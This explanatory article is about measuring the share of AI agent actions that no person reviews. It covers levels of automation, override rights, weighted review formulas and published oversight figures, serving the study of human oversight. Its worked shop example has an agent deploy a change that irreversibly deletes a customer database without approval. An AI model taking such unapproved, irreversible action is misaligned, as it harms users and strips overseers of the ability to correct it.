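# Measuring the share of AI actions taken without human review, and what a right to override is worth

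## Review, monitoring and override: the basic ideas

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does, judge its decisions and can step in when something is wrong. Companies and lawmakers use it as a safeguard where software makes decisions about people or carries out tasks by itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight with the same three parts and calls for at least one human operator.

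In a benefits office, for example, software reads each claim, compares it with tax and employment records, and proposes to pay or refuse. A clerk sees the proposal on a screen and may change it before the letter goes out. How much people control in this office depends on how many decisions they check, whether they can change them, and whether they do. These don't always go together, because a clerk might open every file and change nothing, or have permission to change every decision but open no files.

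An AI action is one step by which an AI system changes something or settles a case. In this office, the natural unit is one decided claim. Human review means that a person examines a particular AI action or its result and has the chance to change it. A manager who looks at the day's totals on a dashboard has therefore not reviewed any claim. The unreviewed share is the proportion of AI actions that no person reviewed. A person overrides an AI action by reversing, replacing or stopping it.

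### Where the person stands

The office could give its clerk any of five positions.

When a clerk decides with advice, the software offers an opinion, but the clerk still has to reach a decision and enter it. Under prior approval, the software fills in the decision, which takes effect only once the clerk consents. The two can look nearly the same on screen, but the clerk can give prior approval with one click, without the thought needed to reach a decision.

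A timed veto reverses the default. The software announces that it will refuse the claim at five o'clock, and does so unless the clerk objects. *Plan or not* (2014), an experiment on people working with a search-and-rescue robot, included a small version of this. Each time the robot finished an action, a beep alerted the person, who then had ten seconds to choose the next one. If the person did nothing, a robot with planning software took the next step of its own plan, so silence counted as consent. A robot without that software kept waiting.

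With monitoring, the letters go out without any pause. The clerk watches the flow and can step in, perhaps by stopping a batch or switching the system off, but has to notice the problem unprompted.

Last, the clerk might check after the claimants have received their letters. Offices with very large numbers of cases often check only a sample. The EDPS points out that, with sampling, the harm may already have happened by the time anyone looks, and a person whose case falls outside the sample gets no check. Complaints can also trigger the check. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for constitutional law, describes EU content moderation rules that allow software to make the initial decision about a post, with qualified staff becoming involved only later.

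Real systems mix these positions, often through escalation, in which a rule or another AI system flags selected actions and passes them to a person. The office might require prior approval for every refusal above a certain sum and only monitor the rest. The statement "a clerk oversees the system" would be true of both that office and one that checked one letter in a thousand, a month late.

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" sort the positions more coarsely. The "loop" is the cycle of taking in information, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when the cycle cannot finish without them, as with advice or prior approval. A person is on the loop when the cycle runs by itself while they watch and can intervene. The European Commission names both in its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, together with "human-in-command", which usually refers to the power to decide whether and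 when to use a system. A timed veto fits neither of the first two phrases well, because the person is shown every action but no action depends on their answer. Checking afterwards doesn't fit them well either, because it happens when the cycle is over.

### The ten levels of automation

Engineers divided automation into levels long before the current AI systems. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator at the surface cannot steer every movement of such an arm, because some corrections are needed before a picture can travel up and a command can travel back. A computer on the vehicle must make those corrections alone while the operator keeps charge of the larger plan, so the system is partly manual and partly automatic. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System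 Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

The table paraphrases the version in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014). The right-hand column is an inference from the definitions.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
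| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request | The action has already happened |
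| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if the computer so decides | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The action has already happened |

This wording dates from 2000. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) explains that in the 1978 original, the person at the lowest levels does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision.

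Only level 6 contains a veto in the strict sense. Level 5 gives the person something stronger, because the action cannot happen without their approval and they can block it by doing nothing. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of the action only after it is done, if at all. The scale does not measure whether an action can be undone, so it misses the power of a benefits clerk at level 7 who can cancel a wrong refusal the next morning. A clerk at level 6 with four seconds per claim has a formal veto but little chance to use it.

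Sheridan and Verplank meant the levels to describe a single decision step, but people can forget this when they call a whole product "level 5". The same office could use level 10 for changes of address and level 5 for refusals.

The scale has had critics for decades. Cummings reports the complaint that it divides roles between person and computer but offers little guidance on how the two might work together. She grants that it is imperfect, but defends it as a language in which engineers could discuss competing designs. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes a more basic objection, which is that a single scale treats more automation as less human control, when this need not be so. The paper puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both. In the benefits office, for example, the software might decide every claim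 but hold the letters for a day, group similar refusals together and let a clerk reverse a whole group at once. The office would have automated more than before, and the clerk may well have more control than when there were hundreds of separate approvals to give each morning.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a different fix, splitting the work into four stages that can each have their own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the office, the software might collect the records by itself (gathering), estimate the claimant's income by itself (analysing), recommend a refusal (choosing) and send nothing until the clerk agrees (carrying out). The clerk has the final say on every claim but relies on the records the software fetched and the income it calculated, which someone looking only at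 the last stage would miss. If the software matched the claimant with someone else's tax file, the refusal may still look sensible on the screen, and the clerk can approve it without reviewing what went into it. The EDPS similarly says that when software only recommends, its recommendation already reflects a series of intermediate steps and decisions by the system.

### Agents and tool calls

In the benefits office, each claim leads to one decision, and enough clerks could read them all. AI agents don't fit this pattern well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A tool is an outside program, and a tool call is a single use of one.

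Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a website. The agent searches the files, opens several, edits one, runs the tests, edits again, installs a missing component and reruns the tests. Each of these steps is a tool call, and a larger job can take hundreds. Some calls read a file without changing anything, so the number of tool calls is not quite the number of AI actions.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, asks by default before each action, which is the simplest form of prior approval. Users can switch to auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time. Anthropic observes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and argues that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells the agent and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but the practical problem is real,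 because answering hundreds of prompts to get one website fixed would be a lot of work.

The problem became pressing in 2025 and 2026 because agents changed and spread at the same time. Anthropic says that within about a year, agents went from running as a single conversation to systems of several agents working for hours. It later reported, from an analysis of Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, that coding agents had become active in a much larger share of software projects since late 2025. Oversight that had suited one assistant and one attentive user now had to cover long runs that nobody was watching.

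*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) introduced one of the newer scales, which sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. Other frameworks, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), have adopted the scale, and the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes it.

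The agent turns to the "approver" only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a step that calls for a sign-off, not before every action. The role is therefore closer to escalation than to the prior approval of level 5 on the older scale. Feng and colleagues also define a user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI", so an agent can have an approver, and satisfy the definition, without any person looking at what it does.

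The observer can read the activity logs and has one control, an emergency switch that shuts off all of the agent's activity. The switch is a form of override, but the observer cannot use it to correct one bad step and let the rest of the run continue. Someone who sees a small mistake three hours into a useful job will therefore have good reason not to use the switch.

### Right, ability and use

"Being in a position to intervene" can mean three things, which people often confuse. The first is an override right, which is formal permission to override, whether or not the person can or does use it. The second is the practical ability to override, which requires enough time, enough information to spot the mistake, controls that work, and no punishment for using them. The third is actual use, which means the person overrides the AI.

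The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment form for EU institutions, distinguishes the right to override from the ability to do so and from actual use. One entry, on whether the operator's task description states that overriding is possible, concerns the right. Others concern ability, such as a cap on each operator's workload, override buttons within easy reach, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Of these entries, only the one on whether the institution records and analyses every override would reveal use. An office could tick only the task description box and still truthfully say that its staff may override the software.

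Two public cases in the 2025 EDPS paper show the difference between lacking the right to override an algorithm and having the right but little ability to use it. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied it. In Poland, job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into categories of support. Advisers there had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

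The third case is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 issued debt notices to welfare recipients by matching tax data against the income they had reported. The EDPS holds that staff had the power in theory to override the notices and understood enough to do so, but that many processed them without proper review because management wanted volume. It classifies this as a problem with the operators' intentions. That classification is open to doubt, because an employee who will miss a target by stopping to check is less able to check than the rules suggest, and it is hard to tell from outside whether such an employee is unable or unwilling.

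A person can also have the ability to override a decision without the right to do so, as when a clerk's login allows changes that office policy forbids. Ability depends on the action as much as on the person. A clerk can withdraw a draft refusal at any time, but nobody can recall an email that an agent has already sent to a customer.

Use is the easiest of the three to count but the hardest to interpret. A clerk who never overrides may have read every file and found every proposal correct. The clerk may also have approved the proposals without reading the files, or read them and shown automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. The office can't tell which happened unless it knows which proposals were wrong.

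## How to calculate the share of unreviewed actions

Even an office that doesn't know which of its software's proposals were wrong can count how many of them a clerk looked at. That count gives the unreviewed share, which is a weighted fraction:

**unreviewed share = Σ w(1 − r) / Σ w**

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the actions". For each action, r is 1 if a person reviewed it and 0 if not, so (1 − r) keeps only the actions nobody reviewed. The weight w sets how heavily an action counts. When every weight is 1, the formula is the number of unreviewed actions divided by the number of all actions. An office that decides 1,000 claims in a week and reviews 300 of them has an unreviewed share of 70%.

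The arithmetic is easy, but someone first has to make three harder decisions: what counts as one action, what counts as review and which weights to use. Each decision can change the result substantially.

### One run, four answers

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to change how an online shop stores its customers' addresses. The agent makes 200 tool calls. The programmer approves 10 of them individually, and the other 190 run without asking for approval. All the agent's edits go into one pull request, a set of proposed code changes that can be reviewed before the project accepts them, and the programmer reads all of it. The agent then deploys the new version with a command that nobody approved. The deployment converts the customer database and deletes the old copy, so it can't be undone.

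Suppose also that 140 of the 200 calls only searched or read files, and that the ten approvals all fell among the other 60.

| Unit | Total | Reviewed | Unreviewed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| Tool call that changes something | 60 | 10 | 83% |
| Finished code change (pull request) | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Irreversible action | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A company could truthfully publish any of these figures. The 95% understates the supervision, since most of the unreviewed calls changed nothing and the programmer later read the outcome of the edits. The 0% overstates it, because a pull request shows only the difference between the old code and the new. It leaves out edits that the agent later overwrote and commands that acted on something other than the code, such as those that sent a file to an outside server or deleted a database.

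The best unit depends on where the harm would come from. Someone worried about faulty code learns most from counting pull requests, while someone worried that an agent will leak data needs to count tool calls.

### What counts as review

Human review means examining the action, but software rarely records whether anyone did. It records clicks, so it is easiest to count a click as review. The formula then sets r to 1 even when a programmer approved a command without reading it.

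*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) deals with this problem for agents whose stated level of autonomy depends on a person's approval. If the approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its configuration suggests. The paper therefore calls for evidence of how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, whether the screen shows them what the action will affect and its consequences, and how good their reviews are when a sample is checked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends tracking each reviewer's approvals per hour and time spent on each item (dwell time). A reviewer who approves 400 actions an hour has, on average, nine seconds for each.

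In the shop example, suppose the programmer answered four of the ten prompts in under a second. If those four don't count as reviews, the unreviewed share by tool call rises only from 95% to 97%. The effect is much larger in a system that asks about every call. If the agent had asked about all 200 calls and the programmer had clicked through 180 of them in under a second, the unreviewed share would be 0% if every answer counts as a review and 90% if the fast ones don't.

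A person can approve a plan without being able to review every step in it. If the agent had first proposed to "update the address format, test it and deploy", and the programmer had agreed, the programmer could not have known from those words that the deployment would delete the old database. Counting that agreement as review of every later step would bring the share of unreviewed actions down to 0% before the agent had done anything. If the plan had given the exact command and the database it would run on, approving it would have amounted to prior approval of that step. It makes sense to count a planned step as reviewed only if the plan was specific enough for the person to notice a mistake in it, and to report all other plan approvals separately.

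Whether a check counts as review also depends on when it happens. A check made the next day counts for a refusal letter, because a clerk can still withdraw the refusal. It doesn't count for an email that an agent has already sent, so r is 0 for that email.

Some cases fall between reviewed and unreviewed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident OpenAI disclosed, in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A log with a single "reviewed" column would mark this run as reviewed, although the agent had hours in which to keep working. The paper proposes measuring the delays from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to remedy.

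A later sample check covers few actions but can still provide information about the rest. If the benefits office sends 10,000 letters and then checks 300 at random, its unreviewed share is 97%. If the clerks find no errors in the 300, the office can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the letters contain an error its clerks would recognise. (If 1% of letters were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.) If the office instead reviewed 5,000 letters at a glance, it would report an unreviewed share of 50% but might know less about its software.

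### Weighting by stakes

A plain count gives a folder search the same weight as the deletion of a database. In a study of tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. People could therefore review none of the irreversible actions and still have an unreviewed share of only 0.8%, provided they reviewed all the others.

Weights are meant to fix this. If the deployment in the shop example has a weight of 100 and every other call has a weight of 1, the weights add up to 299. Unreviewed calls account for 289 of that, so the weighted share is 97%, close to the 95% from plain counting. Now suppose the programmer had skipped one of the ten routine prompts and instead approved the deployment, the step that mattered most. The plain share would still be 95%, because 190 of the 200 calls would still be unreviewed, but the weighted share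 would drop to 190/299, or 64%. If the deployment had a weight of 1,000, the weighted share would drop to 16%.

The weight of 100 is hard to justify because someone has to judge that one deletion matters as much as 100 routine calls. Existing risk scores don't supply such ratios. Anthropic had its Claude model score the risk of individual tool calls from 1 to 10, but it treats the scores as rough comparisons between actions, not precise measurements. Anyone who used the scores as weights would be assuming that an action scored 6 is six times as bad as one scored 1, which the scale doesn't support.

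A simpler way is to sort the actions into tiers and publish a share for each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a similar division, in which automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions while a person still reviews those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low in confidence. A company that followed this advice well would look careless if it published only the overall figure, because its unreviewed share would be high overall but near zero in the highest-risk tier.

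*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) goes further and drops the actions that needed no approval from the denominator. Its "escalation recall" is the fraction of episodes requiring escalation in which the system escalated before acting. Its "escalation precision" is the fraction of escalations in which the person changed the outcome or confirmed a boundary where approval was required. Suppose the shop's rules required approval only for irreversible actions, and the programmer accepted all ten routine prompts unchanged. Only the deployment needed approval, and the agent didn't ask for it, so recall is 0%. Precision is also 0%, because none of the ten prompts changed anything or was required. These two numbers show what went wrong better than the 95% does, but to calculate them, someone must have written down in advance which actions needed approval.

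### Samples and missing totals

The shop's log was complete, but anyone studying agents across thousands of customers has to work from a sample, and the share they calculate can depend on what they sample from.

Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. It notes that such a sample over-represents agents that take many steps. In a hypothetical case, ten coding agents make 900 tool calls each without any review, and ninety office assistants make 10 calls each, all reviewed by a person. The coding agents account for 9,000 of the 9,900 calls, so a random sample of calls will suggest an unreviewed share of about 91%, even though only 10% of the agents work without review.

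Both figures are correct, but the first describes the volume of activity and the second describes how people set up their agents. A researcher can convert the first to the second by weighting each call by 1 divided by the number of calls its agent made. Each agent then counts once, and the formula gives 10%. But this requires knowing which calls came from the same agent, and Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

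Sometimes the denominator is unpublished and has to be estimated from other figures. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this to estimate how much of the work of Anthropic's internal agents people review. Anthropic had not published the total number of transcripts, the records of what its agents do. It had reported that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or 0.1% to 0.2% of the total, and that people review about 50 of the flagged ones. The weekly total is therefore roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts. Fifty reviews cover between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of them, so the unreviewed share is at least 99.9999%.

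That is a reasonable inference from the published numbers, though it covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The figure is easy to misread because the 50 are reviews by people looking for dangerous behaviour, and don't include engineers reading what their own agents produced. Pistillo and colleagues refer at one point to "dedicated human safety review", but in their summary they leave out that qualification and describe the figure as the share of agent activity that people review. The 50 also reached a person after automated flagging and filtering, so they can't represent the rest as the 300 random letters could, and we can learn little from them about the transcripts that no monitor flagged.

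### When software does the counting

A million tool calls are too many to read by hand, so researchers have an AI model label whether a person was involved in each one. Some labels are wrong, and the errors don't always cancel out, so the calculated share can be too high or too low.

Suppose a classifier labels 27% of calls as having no person involved. Those labels are all correct, but the classifier finds only 75% of the calls that had no person involved. The true share is then 0.27/0.75, or 36%. Out of 1,000 calls, 360 had no person involved. The classifier found 270 of them and wrongly labeled the other 90 as involving a person.

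The general rule is that the true share equals the labelled share, multiplied by the proportion of "no person" labels that are correct, and divided by the proportion of person-free calls that the classifier finds. With every label correct, the result depends on the second proportion alone:

| Person-free calls the classifier finds | True share if it labels 27% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 27% |
| 90% | 30% |
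| 75% | 36% |
| 50% | 54% |

Anthropic estimates that 73% of tool calls appear to have a person in the loop in some way, which leaves the 27%. The 75% is hypothetical, but Anthropic did find errors in the same direction when it checked Claude's labels by hand. Claude was nearly always correct when it labeled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labeled calls as having involvement when there was none. This can happen when a transcript contains a person's words but that person isn't directing the agent, as when an agent moderates messages that users have posted. Anthropic therefore advises treating its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

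A larger sample would not make the 27% estimate much more accurate. With almost a million calls, random sampling causes an error of at most about a tenth of a percentage point, while the hypothetical classifier causes one of nine points.

The estimate could also err in the opposite direction, because the classifier receives only the context of a single tool call. A customer's staff may check the agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't observe. The upper bound therefore applies only to human involvement visible in the transcript. If later review is common, the true share of calls that nobody reviews could be below 27%, but Anthropic can't determine from its data how common it is.

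### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Even a perfectly measured unreviewed share doesn't show whether there was enough review. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) try to measure this for companies that use AI to do their own AI research and development. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the process needs (demand) and how much it gets (achieved). They separate both from capacity, the ability to provide oversight, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. A company can have plenty of capacity and not use it because oversight costs money.

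The distinction helps when the number of actions changes but the unreviewed share does not. Suppose a company's agents go from 1,000 actions a day to 10,000, and its staff review enough of them to keep the unreviewed share at 95%. Achieved oversight has risen tenfold, from 50 reviewed actions a day to 500, but the number of unreviewed actions has also risen tenfold, from 950 to 9,500. The share would be 95% whether demand for oversight had grown even faster because the agents took on riskier work, or had fallen because they became much more reliable.

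However, nobody can compute the gap, because demand has no unit and people disagree about how much cost and delay a given amount of safety is worth. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and consider only changes in demand. They propose 14 metrics, most of which indicate whether some aspect of the situation is getting better or worse. Three directly concern human review, and a fourth, Metric 9, tracks defects in AI-generated work by the level of review it received.

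Metric 14 is a permission list. The company writes down which actions its AI systems may take, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and what human approval each one needs, if any. This takes fairly little extra work, because a company that uses agents has to set permissions anyway. Chan and colleagues give three limits. Practice may differ from the document, since managers might grant exceptions freely or approve actions without much thought. The listed actions have to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to compare across companies. Finally, the list doesn't include the systems' reliability, although a very reliable system may need less approval.

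Metric 7 is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run or release a model. Staff would report whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made recommendations that people adopted without significant change, and how they oversaw it. The company could attach the questions to the sign-off it already requires for such decisions. Tool-call logs don't capture this influence, because a person may make every final decision while AI does most of the thinking behind it. The answers are subjective, however, and Chan and colleagues suspect that researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. The survey also doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. The company must first define "high-stakes", and it may regard the results as too sensitive to publish.

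Metric 8 measures how researchers spend their time. Software would monitor researchers' screens and sort what they do into activities, one of which is reviewing AI output. The paper lists several limitations: time is a poor guide to quality, the software can't detect mental effort or thinking done away from the desk, researchers at different levels are hard to compare, and time use can shift for reasons unrelated to AI. Employees may also object to being monitored. Because AI would do the sorting, the metric would also be subject to the classification errors described above.

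Review time may be the most useful complement to the unreviewed share, because the two can be combined. If a team spends ten hours reading all 1,200 of its pull requests in a week, its unreviewed share by pull request is 0%, but it spent an average of only 30 seconds on each. *Toward a Science of Intent* has a similar measure, the number of human-seconds per authorised action.

Some limits apply to the whole set of metrics. Most of the metrics are lagging indicators, so by the time they show a worrying trend, there may be less chance to respond. Companies may define their categories differently. They would also collect most of the data themselves, and might understate their automation for fear of government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent third parties check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*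 has since set out the company's own figures, including some on how well it oversees its agents' actions, and a plan to embed outside evaluators to verify them.

Pistillo and colleagues also warn that if people stay slightly involved in most work, a company-wide average can look moderate while AI leads every task in one line of research. The unreviewed share has the same weakness. It is 10% for a company that leaves a tenth of the actions unreviewed in each of ten equal-sized projects. It is also 10% for a company that fully reviews nine such projects and reviews nothing in one other, which is a more serious problem. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, and to list the major decisions that they will always reserve for people.

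### Reading autonomy from the code

A permission list depends on what a company chooses to write down. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead inspect the agent's orchestration code, the software that connects a language model to its tools and to other agents. They do this without running the agent.

They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. They scored each application's autonomy as low, middle or high on five attributes. Two concern impact: which actions the agent can take, and how far its environment confines it. The other three concern oversight: how the framework directs the interactions between agents, whether the application consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it does. Much of the scoring depends on finding particular settings, such as AutoGen's human_input_mode, which can be "always",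 "terminate" or "never". With "always" the agent seeks a person's input after every step, and with "never" it doesn't wait for anyone once it has started.

Three researchers scored ten agent applications. Seven got the highest autonomy score for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user, and eight could run arbitrary code. These figures count applications, not actions, and the ten were either popular or picked for their significance, so they can't be used to calculate the share of unreviewed actions for agents in general.

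The scorers' agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for the actions an agent can take, partly because developers can add their own tools, which are hard to assess. Cihon and colleagues describe two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as having one sub-agent that involves a person while the sub-agents doing the work run without one. But they score Dream Team at the high-autonomy end for human involvement and GraphRAG at the low end. They also leave open whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click.

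An agent's code and permissions show what it could do, including things it hasn't done yet. If the shop's agent had permission from its first day to delete the database, an inspector could have found that before the first run, while a log of its first thousand harmless calls would not have shown it. Inspection is also safe and takes little effort, since nothing has to run.

Observing an agent in use shows what people do with the permissions. The code may require approval for every step, but it can't show whether the programmer clicks "yes" within a second or the user has switched on auto-approve. Even an AutoGen agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if nobody answers, if its developer has also set an automatic reply. The person then has something closer to a timed veto than to prior approval, and only a record of actual runs would show how often the delay ran out. Running the agent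 can also reveal behaviour, and effects of its surroundings, that nobody would predict from the code.

### What a published figure must state

An interpretable statement for the shop could be: "Of 60 tool calls that changed something, the programmer approved 10 individually before they ran. The programmer read the one pull request in full before accepting it. The one irreversible action, a database deletion, ran without approval. These counts come from the complete log of a single run."

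A reader can calculate any of the shares from the statement, even though it contains no percentages, and can see what the programmer did in each case. The statement lists the irreversible action separately, so no choice of weights can hide it.

A company reporting on millions of actions also needs to give the period and products covered, and say whether it sampled by call, session or customer. If software labelled the data, the company should publish how often the labels were wrong in each direction, because a classifier that "sometimes" missed a case could have missed 30% of cases or 54%. It should also state whether people could have reviewed the work somewhere the data doesn't cover. If it counts approvals as reviews, it should give the typical time per approval and the proportion that people changed or rejected. If it uses weights, it should also publish the unweighted counts.

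## What the published figures count

Most published figures on human involvement in AI work measure something close to the unreviewed share, but not the share itself. They count tool calls that seem to have a person present, decisions a user made, hours that agents ran, or tasks in which someone stepped in. Several come from large, careful studies, but none measures how much a person checked.

### Calls with a person in the loop

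The broadest dataset is Anthropic's random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified each call using the call itself, the conversation so far, and the developer's standing instructions. By Claude's classification, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible.

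The 80% figure describes the agents that make the calls. Their safeguards include approval requirements, but also restricted permissions, which work without human involvement. An agent that can't open the payroll folder has a safeguard even if nobody reviews what it does in other folders.

The 73% is closer to what people usually mean by oversight, but "in some way" is broad. Suppose a traveller asks an airline's agent to move a flight to Friday. The agent makes 30 tool calls to look up the booking, search for seats, compare fares, change the ticket and send a receipt. The traveller only writes the request and reads the final message. A classifier could reasonably mark all 30 calls as having a person in the loop, because a person is taking part in the conversation. But the traveller reviewed none of the calls before they ran, and learned of the new ticket only after the agent had bought it.

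So a correct label doesn't necessarily mean that anyone reviewed the call. Labelling errors are a separate problem, and they led Anthropic to call its involvement figures upper bounds. One of Anthropic's footnotes gives 80%, rather than 73%, as the upper bound on calls with direct human oversight, but the 80% includes agents whose only safeguard may be restricted permissions. The 73% is the better upper bound to use because it is lower and measures human involvement directly.

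The 73% and 0.8% figures can't be combined to find how many of the sample's roughly 8,000 irreversible calls had a person in the loop. It could be all of them or none.

Some of those calls may not have been real actions either. Anthropic can't tell whether an agent is doing real work or being tested. It believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security evaluations, and it can't see whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through.

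Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks. Apparent involvement was 87% for calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Approving many steps one by one is impractical, and Anthropic suggests that complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

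Complexity is different from risk, so this pattern doesn't show that people neglect the most dangerous work. An agent can write a compiler in an isolated folder without endangering anyone, while a task as simple as sending an email can do harm if it goes to the wrong address. But the pattern does affect the average over all calls, which will rise when customers send more simple tasks, even if nobody changes how they supervise. Involvement would be 77% if half the calls were on simple tasks and half on complex ones, and 85% if nine in ten were on simple tasks.

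The mix of industries matters for the same reason. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percentage points. Programmers can test code by running it, which makes it easier to let an agent continue and check the result afterwards. A hospital or bank that quoted the 73% as typical of AI agents would be relying on a figure that comes largely from other kinds of work.

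### What experienced users do

Anthropic can't link API calls into sessions, but it can do so for Claude Code, its own product. It used those records to study how people's supervision differs with experience. Among newer users, with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

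Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the first percentage is a share of sessions and the second is a share of turns, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much supervision was lost or gained.

Interruptions also rise partly because auto-approve changes how users correct Claude. A user who approves each action can correct Claude by refusing a prompt. With auto-approve on, there are no prompts, so the user has to interrupt instead. Someone who switched to auto-approve and caught as many mistakes as before would therefore be recorded as interrupting more. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this when it notes that new users rarely need to interrupt, and adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

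People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. In 7% the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of their turns. The 91% of turns that nobody interrupted include some that the user followed line by line and some that ran while the user was away.

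The auto-approve and interruption figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so a user had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750. These are unusually heavy users, and they may have liked auto-approve from the beginning. Some of the increase in auto-approve from 20% to over 40% could therefore come from which users stay that active, rather than from users changing their habits with experience. The figures also predate a change to the default. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had announced that an automatic mode would become the standard setting in Claude Code.

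Users on full auto-approve can still have a say, because Claude sometimes stops on its own to ask questions. On complex tasks, it does so more often than people interrupt it. About 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 11% asked for approval or confirmation before an action. A user on auto-approve may therefore still approve the most important step before Claude takes it. But Claude chooses when to ask, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

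Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this drop as a sign that people needed to step in less, and the higher interruption rate among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Either reading may be right, but together they leave it unclear what result would have counted as evidence that people were paying less attention.

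### Who makes the decisions

People can shape an agent's work by deciding what it should do, without approving or interrupting anything. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It then credited each decision to the user or to Claude.

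On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

The second number doesn't imply an unreviewed share of 80%, because making a decision is different from reviewing one. If Claude chooses a database and the user considers the choice and lets it stand, Claude made the decision and a person reviewed it. A user can also decide that the agent should delete all inactive accounts and never look at which accounts it deleted. The 70% doesn't guarantee much control either, because a vague plan can leave the harmful part to the execution, as with the online shop's database.

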